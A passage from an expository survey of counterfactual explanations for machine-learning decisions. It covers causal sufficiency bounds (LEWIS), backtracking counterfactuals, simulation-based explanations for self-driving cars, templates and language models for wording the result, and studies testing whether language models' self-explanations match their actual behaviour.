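Many lending models involve no chance. If the lender re-entered Maeve's application with only the purpose changed, such a model would return a definite yes or no. LEWIS gives a probability because changing one feature may change others by an unknown amount, and because it estimates the result from the records of similar people. Maeve could easily read the 28% as her chance of approval on a second application, which would be wrong if the model gives the same answer every time.

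Past decisions can give a minimum for sufficiency without determining its exact value. Suppose a lender has approved 70 of 100 applicants with high savings and 40 of 100 with low savings, and the two groups are otherwise alike. If all the low savers had had high savings, the lender would have approved about 70 of them. At most 40 of those 70 are people it actually approved, so at least 30 must come from the 60 it refused. The sufficiency of high savings is therefore at least 30 of 60, or 50%.

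The score could be higher than 50%, because the lender might have turned down some of the 40 if they had had more savings, and approved more of the 60 instead. The records are consistent with a rule under which all 60 would have got the loan, so they only place the score between 50% and 100%. If higher savings never count against anyone, an assumption Galhotra and colleagues call monotonicity, the score is exactly 50%.

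Their general bounds follow the same reasoning. Write o for approval, o′ for refusal and do(x) for setting everyone's value to x. Leaving out k, which appears as a condition in every term, sufficiency lies between

[Pr(o′, x) + Pr(o′, x′) − Pr(o′ | do(x))] / Pr(o′, x′)

and

[Pr(o | do(x)) − Pr(o, x)] / Pr(o′, x′),

with 0 replacing a negative lower bound and 1 replacing an upper bound above 1. With the invented records, the lower bound is (0.15 + 0.30 − 0.30) / 0.30 = 0.5. The upper one is (0.70 − 0.35) / 0.30, which is more than 1. For necessity, the bounds have the same form with approval and refusal swapped, and x and x′ swapped.

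In real records, high and low savers differ in other ways. Older applicants may have both more savings and longer credit histories, for instance. The causal diagram shows which of these shared causes to adjust for. If the records include enough of them, and monotonicity holds, LEWIS can calculate a single figure:

sufficiency = [Σ_c Pr(o | c, x) × Pr(c | x′) − Pr(o | x′)] / Pr(o′ | x′)

The sum runs over the values c of the shared causes. If age is the shared cause, for example, the sum weights the approval rate of high savers in each age group by the number of low savers in that group. Without a diagram, LEWIS assumes there are no shared causes. It then subtracts the low savers' approval rate from the high savers' and divides by the low savers' refusal rate. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a correlation, and that a causal reading depends on both assumptions being true.

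The words "necessity" and "sufficiency" have other definitions that need no causal model. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define the sufficiency of a factor as the proportion of cases with the factor that have the output. Its necessity is the proportion of cases with the output that have the factor. They object to the claim by Galhotra and colleagues that non-causal uses of the terms are misleading. The invented records, with monotonicity assumed, show how far the definitions differ:

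| Score for high savings | Watson and colleagues | Galhotra and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficiency | 70% of high savers got the loan | 50% of refused low savers would have got it with high savings |
| Necessity | 64% of people who got the loan had high savings | 43% of approved high savers would have failed with low savings |

Both sets of figures are legitimate descriptions of the lender's decisions, but only those on the right could go in a counterfactual sentence. However, the framework of Watson and colleagues can also give causal scores if the analyst uses cases generated by interventions.

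LEWIS can also score a feature that the algorithm never receives. Galhotra and colleagues mention an online shop that set prices by how close customers lived to competitors' stores. The algorithm did not use income, but poorer customers tended to live further from those stores and so paid more. A search limited to the algorithm's inputs would produce sentences about distance but not about income.

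Galhotra and colleagues tested LEWIS on four real data sets, covering credit, income, reoffending and drug use. Real data don't show what would have happened under other circumstances, so they could check only whether the explanations fitted earlier studies and common sense. For a firmer test, they generated 10,000 artificial credit records from known equations, and the estimated scores came close to the true ones. When they broke the monotonicity assumption, the error stayed below 5% for moderate violations (under 0.25 on their measure). They also had LEWIS recommend changes for 1,000 refused cases, aiming for a 90% chance of approval, and every time it found the least demanding changes that met the target. They did not test the sentences on readers.

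### Backtracking counterfactuals

Pearl's second step breaks a causal law, since Bob holds his fire even though the captain has given the signal. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the equations and changes the background factors instead. If Bob didn't fire, the captain can't have given the signal, so the prisoner would have lived. Philosophers have long argued over which reading is correct. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives a general mathematical definition of the backtracking reading and treats the two readings as suited to different questions.

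The difference matters for the applicant when the sentence begins "If your savings had been £25,000". Under an intervention, the money simply appears in her account. Under backtracking, it must have come from a higher income, a higher background term or both:

| How savings reach 25 | Income | Background term | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervention | 30 | 2, with the savings equation suspended | 80 |
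| Backtracking through the background term | 30 | 15 | 80 |
| Backtracking through income | 56 | 2 | 106 |
| Backtracking through both | 43 | 8.5 | 93 |

To choose among these histories, the explainer has to specify how readily each background factor could have been different. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest, as one option, giving a history with background factors u* a probability proportional to e^(−d(u*, u)), where u is the actual factors and d is a distance between the two. Choosing d raises the same problem of measuring closeness that arose for features, but now for the features' causes.

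One proposal for explaining a model's output is to start from the other output and find the features that would most likely have led to it. In the loan example, an extra £1,000 in either background factor adds two points to the score, directly or through savings. The applicant was 26 points short, so the two factors together had to be £13,000 higher. If both were equally free to vary and the distance is squared, the most likely history adds £6,500 to each. In thousands of pounds, her income would have been 36.5 and her savings 18.25 − 5 + 8.5 = 21.75. The sentence becomes "If you had been offered the loan, you would most likely have had an income of £36,500 and savings of £21,750."

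That sentence describes a plausible version of the applicant who succeeds, but it does not tell her what to do. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore recommend interventions for people who want to act, and consider backtracking promising for those who want to understand, diagnose or contest a decision. They cite experiments in which people backtracked more when a question concerned the causes of the imagined change, and mostly did not when it concerned the effects. Their recommendation seems doubtful, though, when someone contests a decision because of a wrong entry. The applicant's finances did not cause the clerk's error, so backtracking from it would introduce changes that never happened.

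Backtracking requires less causal knowledge than intervention. It depends only on which features each set of background factors produces. Two different causal diagrams can therefore give identical answers, so the answers can't show which feature causes which. Backtracking also can't answer a question that supposes two variables differ if the equations always make them equal.

The 2022 paper contains worked examples but no experiments. Kladny and colleagues then made the idea practical for images with a method called DeepBC. It trains a neural network for each causal equation, infers an image's background factors, and looks for the smallest change in those factors that produces the requested difference. They show that Wachter and colleagues' search is a special case of DeepBC.

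DeepBC was tested on handwritten digits and photographs of celebrities. In the digit data, thicker strokes tend to be brighter. To show what a digit would have looked like if it had been brighter, DeepBC returned one that was both brighter and thicker. An intervention on brightness would have left the thickness unchanged and could have produced a combination that never occurs in the data. DeepBC needs a known causal diagram with no unrecorded common causes, which is easier to guarantee for digits than for loan applicants.

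### CEMA: simulation in place of a fixed diagram

A causal diagram suits a loan application, which has the same few features every time. Traffic is harder to diagram because vehicles come and go and each driver reacts to the others. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that a structural causal model of such a scene would be very large and would often need to be rebuilt. Their system, CEMA, explains the decisions of a self-driving car with a simulator that predicts how the scene could develop.

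Suppose a car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down, and a passenger asks why. CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and runs the simulator forward 100 times. The other vehicle slows down in only some of the runs, and the car changes lanes in only some of them. CEMA then looks for two kinds of cause. It finds the car's purpose by comparing the runs with and without the lane change on outcomes such as travel time and collisions. It finds what in the traffic prompted the decision by fitting a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from the other vehicles' behaviours, and ranking those behaviours by their weight in the model. The passenger learns that changing lanes shortens the journey because the other vehicle is slower and is braking.

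Most of CEMA's answers are therefore because-sentences, although it computes them from counterfactual runs. It can also state the counterfactual directly. In one scenario, the car merges in front of a vehicle that has stopped to let it in. When asked what would have happened if that vehicle had driven on, CEMA answers, "We would slow down and give way."

The ranking depends on correlation across the simulated runs. Gyevnar and colleagues chose this because earlier psychological research suggests that people pick out causes in a similar way. But a behaviour that merely accompanies the real cause in most runs could also rank highly, and the method does not intervene on single behaviours to separate the two.

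The causes CEMA identified agreed with experts' explanations in four simulated driving scenarios. Gyevnar and colleagues then raised the number of vehicles in one scenario to 20, which gave 180 features, most of them irrelevant, and CEMA still found the main causes. Reducing the number of runs to as few as five made the ranking less certain but did not change the main causes.

In a user study, 54 participants watched videos of the scenarios and wrote explanations of the car's behaviour. Another 200 people then rated a mix of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. CEMA's explanations scored about 3.3 on average and the human ones 0.16 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. When the survey didn't mark which explanations came from CEMA, the gap was 0.22 and statistically significant.

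Participants who filled in a trust questionnaire after reading the explanations gave slightly higher ratings (by 0.11 points) than those who filled it in before. The explanations included human ones as well as CEMA's, so the difference cannot be attributed to CEMA alone. Neither measure shows whether participants could predict what the car would do next.

### Causal models for text

Recent work has extended causal models to language models, which take text as input instead of a short list of features. Changing one fact in a text raises the same difficulty as changing the applicant's income, since other parts may have to change too. *LIBERTy* (2026) starts from a causal model of the concepts behind a text, and a language model writes the text from those concepts. To create a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, updates the concepts it affects, and has the language model write a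 new text with its random variation switched off. It then gives this text to the model being explained and records the new prediction.

The researchers use the causal model to test explanations. Because they built the model, they know how much each concept affected the prediction and can compare this with the effect given in the explanation. They test both single cases and average effects across all the data. A good score shows that an explanation method works when the causal equations are known, which is not the case for real documents.

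Another difficulty is that language models usually choose each word partly at random, so when a changed prompt leads to a different answer, the cause may be the change or chance. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes an approach that treats the random draws as background factors. The program infers draws that could have produced the actual answer, changes the prompt, and generates a new answer with the same draws. Many draws fit any one answer, so the result is still partly random. The method always makes the words of the original answer more likely to reappear, which may hide some of the effect of the changed prompt.

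Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, disputes the practice of inferring the hidden random draws behind an output. A company could change how its software makes these draws without changing the probability of any word. Most people would still call it the same language model, but the inferred draws, and therefore the counterfactual answers, could be different. Beckers instead treats chance as part of the causal model itself, so there are no hidden draws to infer. This simpler method works on any language model that a person can query, without access to its internal workings. A sentence based on it could state how likely a different answer would have been under the changed prompt, but not which answer the user would have received.

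## Putting the computed change into words

A search or a causal model produces numbers, which a program must turn into a sentence. For the loan applicant, the simplest search returns an income of 56 and savings of 12, with approval as the new output. The program can put these values into a fixed template, use rules to derive a sentence from a causal graph, or pass the values to a language model. A template stays closest to the computed result. A language model writes more naturally but can leave out a condition or add a claim that isn't in the result.

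### Templates

A template for the loan could be "If your [feature] had been [value], you would have been [outcome]." The program compares the actual application with the changed one, finds that only income differs, and prints "If your income had been £56,000, you would have been offered the loan." If savings differ too, it adds a second condition with "and". LEWIS uses a similar template with an extra slot for a probability.

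Stepin and colleagues note that templates always produce grammatical text but take a lot of expert work to write and maintain. The constructed lender needs only a few phrases, but a lender with thirty features would need a phrase and a unit for each.

Templates can also explain a chain of reasoning. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) uses them for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with a table of probabilities for each one. When a user enters known facts, the network updates the probabilities of the other variables. In the paper's example, a small network covers lung disease, and a patient has an abnormal X-ray but no tuberculosis. The X-ray makes it more likely that the patient has either tuberculosis or lung cancer, and the absence of tuberculosis then makes cancer more likely. The program traces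 such chains from the known facts to the disease, ranks them by how much they change the odds of the disease, and fills in a template for each step of the strongest chains.

One version of the template begins with "Usually, if". It gives the conclusion a doctor would draw from knowing only that the patient has one of the two diseases, then describes how ruling out tuberculosis affects that conclusion. Only the doctor's knowledge differs between the two cases, so this isn't a counterfactual about the patient's health.

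In a user study, 25 people who worked in computing or engineering compared three explanations of the lung network. The researchers excluded four participants for misunderstanding the task or rushing it. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how well each explanation helped them understand the change in probability. The step-by-step text scored 4.1, a plain statement of the change 3.24, and an older method that lists the evidence for and against 3.15. Participants chose the step-by-step text as the most helpful 27 times out of 41. The study did not test the "Usually, if" wording. It measured how well participants thought they understood a medical network, and did not test whether clinicians could use it.

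### Rules that read a causal graph

Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models*, derive the sentence from the causal graph. They use their method, Structural Causal Explanations, to answer questions about why a person's value on some variable is high or low. Their example is Hans, a patient aged 93.8 who scores 58.8 for food habits, 2.6 for health and 26.2 for mobility. In the causal graph, age affects food habits and health, food habits affect health, and health affects mobility.

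The program first checks that the question makes sense. "Why is Hans's mobility bad?" is valid only if his mobility is below average, and it is, because the average is 35.6. The program then looks at the direct causes of mobility and applies three rules:

- If a cause pushed the variable in the direction it actually went, write "because".
- If a cause pushed it the other way, write "although".
- If there are several causes, add "mostly" to the one with the strongest effect.

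To choose between "because" and "although", the program needs to know whether the cause raises or lowers the variable, and whether each value is above or below average. It repeats the process for the causes of each cause until it reaches a variable that has none:

| Cause and effect | Normal effect | Hans's values | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health on mobility | Better health raises mobility | Both below average | "because" |
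| Age on health | Greater age lowers health | Age above average, health below | "because", with "mostly" |
| Food habits on health | Better habits raise health | Food habits above average, health below | "although" |

The program leaves out the effect of age on food habits because it has already used both to explain health. Slightly reworded, the result is "Hans's mobility is bad because his health is bad, mostly because of his age, although his food habits are good."

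The formula Zečević and colleagues print for these rules reverses "because" and "although" for the two causes of health. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) gives a version that matches the worked example.

The sentence about Hans is a because-sentence, so it doesn't describe a situation in which his mobility would have been better. Dhami and Kersting acknowledge that the method's "why" is not directly tied to counterfactuals. A counterfactual version would need a different value for one of the causes, a target for mobility, and equations that give the size of each effect as well as its direction. Suppose the target is average mobility and each extra point of health adds two points of mobility. Hans's mobility is 9.4 points below average, so the sentence would be "If Hans's health had been 7.3 instead of 2.6, his mobility would have been average."

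The rules can also pick a different feature than a counterfactual search does. Suppose the loan applicant asks why her score is low, and the program compares her with the five past applicants from the distance calculation. Their average income was 37 and their average savings were 15.8, so she is below average on both. The rules would attach "mostly" to her savings because the lender counts them double, but the closest change is in her income. The word depends only on the size of the effect per unit, so the rules would still attach it to her savings if they were only £1 below average.

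A wrong graph also gives a wrong sentence. When Zečević and colleagues used a graph that an algorithm had inferred from data, the resulting text attributed Hans's bad health mostly to his good food habits. This was absurd enough to make the algorithm's mistake easy to spot.

They also surveyed 22 people, who judged which variables affect which, and which causes matter most, in four everyday examples. The researchers built graphs from the answers and generated explanations from them. These explanations were closer to the expected ones than those based on algorithms' graphs, although participants disagreed more as the number of variables grew. The survey suggests that people can supply reasonable causal graphs, but the researchers didn't ask about the sentences, so it doesn't show whether anyone finds them helpful.

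Dhami and Kersting extended the method to changes over time. A variable's earlier value can now be one of its causes, so Hans's mobility this year may depend on his mobility last year. A sentence that followed every cause back through every year would be too nested to follow, so the program builds a tree of causes and writes one sentence for each variable. It can drop weak causes, stop after a set number of steps, and merge explanations that repeat from year to year. In one output, Hans's mobility has been below average for three years because of his poor mobility a year earlier and his weak health in the current year.

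Dhami and Kersting also applied the method to a character in a simple video game, where the program can list an action's effects, such as a lower score after targeting an enemy. They did not turn the output into counterfactual sentences or test it on readers.

### Language models as writers

A language model can describe a feature even if no one has prepared a phrase for it. In the work described here, another program computes the change and the language model only puts it into words. This differs from asking a model to explain its own output.

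In *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, Fredes and Vitrià (2024) gave GPT-4o one, three or five counterfactuals at a time and asked it for advice in plain language. The counterfactuals concerned a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. GPT-4o first listed the reasons it found. It then wrote a short program to count how many counterfactuals fitted each reason, and based the emphasis of its advice on the counts.

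Their main example shows how putting the computed change into words can go wrong. A married 41-year-old man has a school education and a blue-collar job. One of his five counterfactuals makes him divorced and gives him a professional job. Another makes him self-employed and female. GPT-4o's advice presents divorce, a professional job and self-employment as separate factors and leaves out sex. The counterfactuals don't show that any of these factors would have changed the prediction on its own. GPT-4o also wrote that divorced people have higher incomes, which turns a fact about one classifier's prediction into a claim about the world.

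Fredes and Vitrià tested the advice by trying to recover a counterfactual from it. They gave GPT-4o the person's original details, the advice and a description of the data, but not the counterfactuals, and asked for an example that would get the higher-income prediction. They ran that example through the classifier. Across 100 cases, the success rate ranged from 72% to 93%, depending on the prompt and the number of counterfactuals. The best result came from five counterfactuals and a prompt with no worked example. The most elaborate prompt, which merged three separate explanations into one, did worst.

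The advice probably helps less than these rates suggest. GPT-4o has presumably learned from its training data that degrees and professional jobs go with higher pay, and Fredes and Vitrià do not report how often it would have succeeded without the advice. It can also combine suggestions. For the 41-year-old, it produced a self-employed professional with a bachelor's degree, so the success is little evidence that any one of those changes would have worked alone. The master's thesis behind the paper, Fredes Cáceres (2024), *LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, describes a planned comparison of text and tables among people seeking loans, which was still under way at the time.

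Changes to a network of linked items are harder to describe. Giorgi, Campagnano and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models*, started with a model that assigns scientific papers to topics based on their words and citations. A counterfactual changes a paper's words or removes citations until the model predicts a different topic. The researchers gave language models of five sizes descriptions of the network before and after the change. Each model wrote an explanation and filled in a form, which the researchers scored on six facts, such as which paper the explanation was about, the paper's new topic and its links after the change.

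The smallest model got none of the facts right. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, identified the right paper in 62% to 88% of cases, depending on the data and the type of change. It correctly listed the paper's words after the change in only 35% to 58%. Answers counted only if they were completely right, so some failures may have been small. The scores cover only the form, so the prose could contain other mistakes.

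Giorgi and colleagues then asked people to rate the largest model's explanations, using only those that got at least five of the six facts right. On a five-point scale, overall clarity averaged 3.8 when the words had changed and 3.0 when the citations had. Changes to citations therefore remained harder to explain, even among explanations that got most of the facts right.

Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, looked for films whose removal from a person's viewing history would push the top recommendation out of the top five. This took about 10 to 21 films on average, depending on the search method. A sentence naming all of them would be tedious, so they gave a language model up to 20 of the removed films and up to 20 of the others, and had it write a short description of what set the removed ones apart. They gave it only the films' genres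 and release years, to keep it from relying on what it already knew about them.

Classifiers trained on human judgements scored each description for correctness, informativeness and quality of language. Correctness is the share of removed films that fit the description. Informativeness is that share minus the share of remaining films that fit.

After extra training aimed at these qualities, correctness ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across the combinations of search method and language model, and informativeness from 0.08 to 0.22. The typical description therefore fitted about half of the removed films at best, and fitted the remaining films almost as well. Language quality was much higher, at 0.59 to 0.86. The description "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s" got full marks for language but −0.20 for informativeness, because it fitted the remaining films better than the removed ones.

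These descriptions follow the words "Because you watched", so the summary drops the what-if form of the original result. The search showed that removing a particular list of films would change the recommendation, not that removing every 1990s comedy would. Cahlik and colleagues could have tested the broader claim by removing all the films that fit the description and running the recommender again, but their scores don't measure this.

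### What to mention, and how

The template or prompt must produce a sentence that names every change the new output depends on. If the search raises income to £45,900 and savings to £17,100, the sentence must give both figures, joined by "and". If either an income of £56,000 or savings of £25,000 would be enough on its own, the sentence needs "or". Joining them with "and" would still give a true sentence, but the applicant would think she needed both.

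Sevilla and colleagues' program decides whether to present two pieces of evidence together. It multiplies their separate effects on the odds and compares the product with their joint effect. In one example, A and B are each as likely to be true as false, and C is true only if both are. The odds of C start at 1 to 3. Learning that A is true triples them, and so does learning that B is true. Tripling the odds twice gives 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%, but C is certain once both A and B are true. Two separate statements would understate the combined effect, so the program presents the two pieces of evidence together.

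The sentence can also state what stays the same. In *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) begin some of their explanations with "If nothing else changes in your circumstances". A decision tree reaches an output through a series of questions about the features. Here the tree has predicted a low risk of heart disease, and the person wants to know what could change without raising it. The answer includes several factors, such as weight or blood pressure, any one of which could change. Without the opening condition, a reader could think that all of them could change at once.

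For the loan, "and your savings had still been £12,000" is more precise than "if nothing else had changed", because it names the feature most likely to change with income. When there are many features, naming them all would take too long, so the general phrase is more practical.

The heart-risk explanation is also about the future, and Maruf and colleagues call this kind of explanation "transfactual". "If your income rises to £56,000" suits an applicant planning to reapply, while "had been" suits one checking a past decision. Changing the tense turns a statement about a past application into a prediction about the next one.

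An applicant who reads "at least £56,000" knows that a higher income would also have been enough, whereas one who reads "£56,000" has to guess. The program can safely write "at least" for this lender because extra income never lowers the score. "Between £56,000 and £70,000" would wrongly suggest that the lender might refuse someone who earns £75,000. If the program rounds a minimum, it should round up, because an applicant earning £55,000 would score 79 and be refused.

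Probabilities can appear as words, numbers or both. Sevilla and colleagues choose a word according to the change in the logarithm of the odds:

| Change in log-odds | Word |
| --- | --- |
| More than 10 | "certainly" |
| 1 to 10 | "strongly" |
| 0.5 to 1 | "moderately" |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | "weakly" |
| Less than 0.1 | "tenuously" |

If these are natural logarithms, "strongly" covers multiplying the odds by anything from about 2.7 to about 22,000. The method also tends to overestimate the strength of the evidence compared with a standard algorithm. Maruf and colleagues give both words and figures, writing that one outcome is "a great deal more likely" than another and adding "54% vs 11%" in brackets. This seems better, because the words make the sentence easier to read and the figures show what the words mean.

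The last choice is whether to address what the reader probably expects. In another of Maruf and colleagues' examples, a decision tree assigns a child a priority place at a nursery. The child already has good childcare, and most children in that position go on the waiting list, so the result may look like a mistake. In the explanation, the reader first learns that the data would indeed lead one to expect the waiting list, and then that a priority place is almost certain for children who have good childcare but also average health and parents with challenging jobs.

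The program looks for such conflicts by comparing the tree's prediction with the outcome expected from a single feature. It covers both unlikely outcomes that happened and likely ones that did not. The loan applicant has saved £2,000 more than is typical for her income, so her sentence might be "Although you have saved more than most people on your income, you would have needed an income of £56,000 to get the loan."

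Users in Maruf and colleagues' first study generally rated these explanations at least as highly as ones that only followed the tree's questions. The ratings covered completeness, help in understanding the system's reasoning, and encouragement to act on the prediction. The explanations were especially valuable to users who had expected a different outcome. Maruf and colleagues stress that the program inferred plausible expectations from the data and had no information about what each user actually expected.

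In a second study, users were asked to understand a prediction, change it or keep it, and chose follow-up questions to ask. For all three goals, they most often asked what would lead to a specific different prediction. They rated the answers highly for changing the prediction and favorably for the other two goals. People therefore seem to want counterfactual information even when they don't plan to act on it, although the study measured their opinions, not what they learned.

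### Reading the sentence back

A program can check the finished sentence by extracting the changed features, their new values and the stated output from the sentence alone. It then copies every other feature from the actual case, runs the model, and compares the result with the stated output. Fredes and Vitrià's test is similar, but there the language model generates a new case from the advice, whereas this check makes only the changes stated in the sentence.

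Suppose the search has raised the applicant's income to 45.9 and her savings to 17.1, and a language model has written two versions of the result:

| Sentence | Values used | Score | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "If your income had been £45,900 and your savings £17,100, you would have been offered the loan." | Income 45.9, savings 17.1 | 80.1, an offer | Passes |
| "If your income had been £45,900, you would have been offered the loan." | Income 45.9, savings 12 | 69.9, a refusal | Fails |

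The shorter sentence reads better, and its one number is correct. A check that only looked for each number in the computed result would accept it, but running the model shows that a condition is missing.

The program that extracts the values must not have access to the original search result, or it might fill in the missing savings and pass the faulty sentence. Alternatives joined by "or" each need a separate run. For a range, one run at the lowest values is enough for this lender. The £43,000 sentence from the causal model also gives savings of £18,500, so the program can enter both values. If the sentence gave only the income, the program would need the savings equation to calculate the savings.

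Some sentences can't be checked because they contain no value to enter, such as "A higher income would have helped" and the sentence about Hans. Others pass the check but give a larger change than necessary, like the £82,000 sentence from an inexact search. To catch these, the program has to compare the sentence with the smallest change as well as with the model's output.

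## When a language model writes its own counterfactual

The searches described earlier run the model on a changed input before a program writes the sentence. With a language model, it is easier to ask the model what would have changed its answer. The model then writes the sentence one word after another, as it writes any other text. This process does not include running the model on the changed input, so the sentence is not guaranteed to be true of the model.

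*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A language model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have led to a low-risk prediction, and the model answers that a pressure of 110 would have. To check this, the doctor has to give the model the same patient with a pressure of 110.

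### Testing the sentence on its author

Researchers have turned this check into a standard test:

1. Give the model an input and record its answer.
2. Ask it for the smallest change that would lead to a different answer.
3. Submit the changed input in a new conversation that contains no trace of the first two steps.
4. Record whether the answer changed, and measure the size of the change.

The new conversation matters because the model might otherwise repeat its first answer, or reverse that answer only to match its own claim that the change would reverse it. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) used an early version of the test and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the task.

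*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In one task, the models labeled film reviews as positive or negative. In the other, they decided whether a short text implies a given statement. In the paper's example, a model labels "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as negative. It then rewrites the review as "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", and labels the new version positive in a new conversation.

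Larger models passed far more often. The table gives the share of edits that changed the model's answer, averaged over three ways of asking for the edit:

| Task | Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | LLaMA-3 | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews | Qwen-2.5 | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| Implied statements | LLaMA-3 | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| Implied statements | Qwen-2.5 | 51.4% | 93.6% |

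Each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Kalyvas and colleagues measured closeness as 1 minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text. Closeness was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9 and depended much less on size.

The wording of the request also made a difference. When the model first listed the words behind its answer and then changed only those, it produced the closest edits in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. In 15 of 20, it also produced the edits that best matched the passages people had marked as evidence. But this method didn't reliably make the edits work. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model edited film reviews, closeness was 0.90, up from 0.74 with a plain request, but the share of successful edits fell from 92% to 82%.

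A high success rate on film reviews is also weaker evidence than it seems. Any good writer can turn a negative review into a positive one, and almost any classifier would then change its label. The example above replaces every critical phrase, so a reader can't tell which of them affected the label. Kalyvas and colleagues note that their measure doesn't compare an edit with the smallest one possible, which nobody can find by listing every possible text.

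### True but useless, or small but false

Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by making the set of possible inputs small enough to list. In one of their three tasks, a model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. There are 80 ages and 24 levels of education, so 1,920 queries are enough to get the model's answer for every possible input and find the smallest change that would alter each answer. The other two tasks, on house prices and heart disease, had four features each.

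When the request didn't mention the size of the change, the seven models usually proposed changes that worked but were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but its changes exceeded the smallest one that would have worked by 16% of the width of the data for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. Asked to edit a house so that its predicted price exceeded $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases.

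When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models made changes that were too small. The average success rate on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any task.

Suppose the invented lender used a language model that happened to follow the lender's formula. If asked what would have changed its answer, the model might write that an income of £200,000 would have been enough, which is true but nearly useless to the applicant. If asked for the smallest change, it might write that £40,000 would have been enough. That is false, because an income of £40,000 gives a score of 64 and she would still have been refused. She could waste a year by relying on that answer.

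Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. They ruled out inconsistent answers because 91% of one model's failed changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. They also ruled out arithmetic, at least for o3, which picked the closest of four houses every time. In 30 randomly chosen examples of the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote out before answering, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the changed input, and it often wrote as if the classifier were some other system. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

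They found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues found that model size had a strong effect. Both findings could hold if reversing a review mostly requires skill at rewriting, while finding the smallest change requires the model to predict its own answers accurately. Both studies used models that have since been surpassed, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

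Some models struggle even when they are not asked to keep changes small. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that open models of up to 70 billion parameters often wrote counterfactuals that did not change their own answers. The tasks included mathematics problems with whole-number answers, where reaching a chosen number is presumably harder than switching between two labels.

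*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations shouldn't rely on a single run, because language models' answers vary by chance. A careful tester would run both the original and the changed input several times.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

The test above needs an explanation that names a specific change, and most explanations language models write for their answers are less specific. Researchers therefore also measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to altered questions. The predictor, a person or another language model, sees a question and the model's answer, then guesses the model's answer to an altered question, once without the explanation and once with it. The gain is the accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it.

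In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested with 28 volunteers whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and the questions were yes-or-no puzzles that depend on unstated facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct guesses out of 700. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that may come from considering the same question twice, but the explanations seem to have made people more confident without making them much more accurate.

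The way the researchers altered the questions mattered more than the explanations did:

| Alteration | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New version written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New version written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New version written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| An assumption reversed (France has a president, not a king) | 36% | 40% |
| Relevant facts added | 76% | 82% |
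| Key word replaced ("car" becomes "sports car") | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity changed ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82% | 84% |

Each row has 100 guesses, so a gain of four points is only four guesses. The differences between rows are much larger. A researcher who used only questions written by language models would conclude that the explanations were worthless, while one who only added facts would find a modest benefit.

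The participants' comments show how an explanation can mislead people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct guess to a wrong one.

Explanations improved language models' guesses far more than people's. Averaged over the conditions, they added about 30 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's guess matched the human guess only about 60% of the time. A large gain for a language model is therefore poor evidence that people will benefit.

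In June, the same researchers compared several kinds of explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used questions about short passages, and the altered question was simply another question about the same passage. Some explanations were feature attributions put into words. A program measured which parts of the passage most affected the answer, and a template or a language model turned the result into a sentence. In others, the model justified its answer afterwards or reasoned step by step before giving it. GPT-5-mini did the predicting, and the table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to its rate of exact matches:

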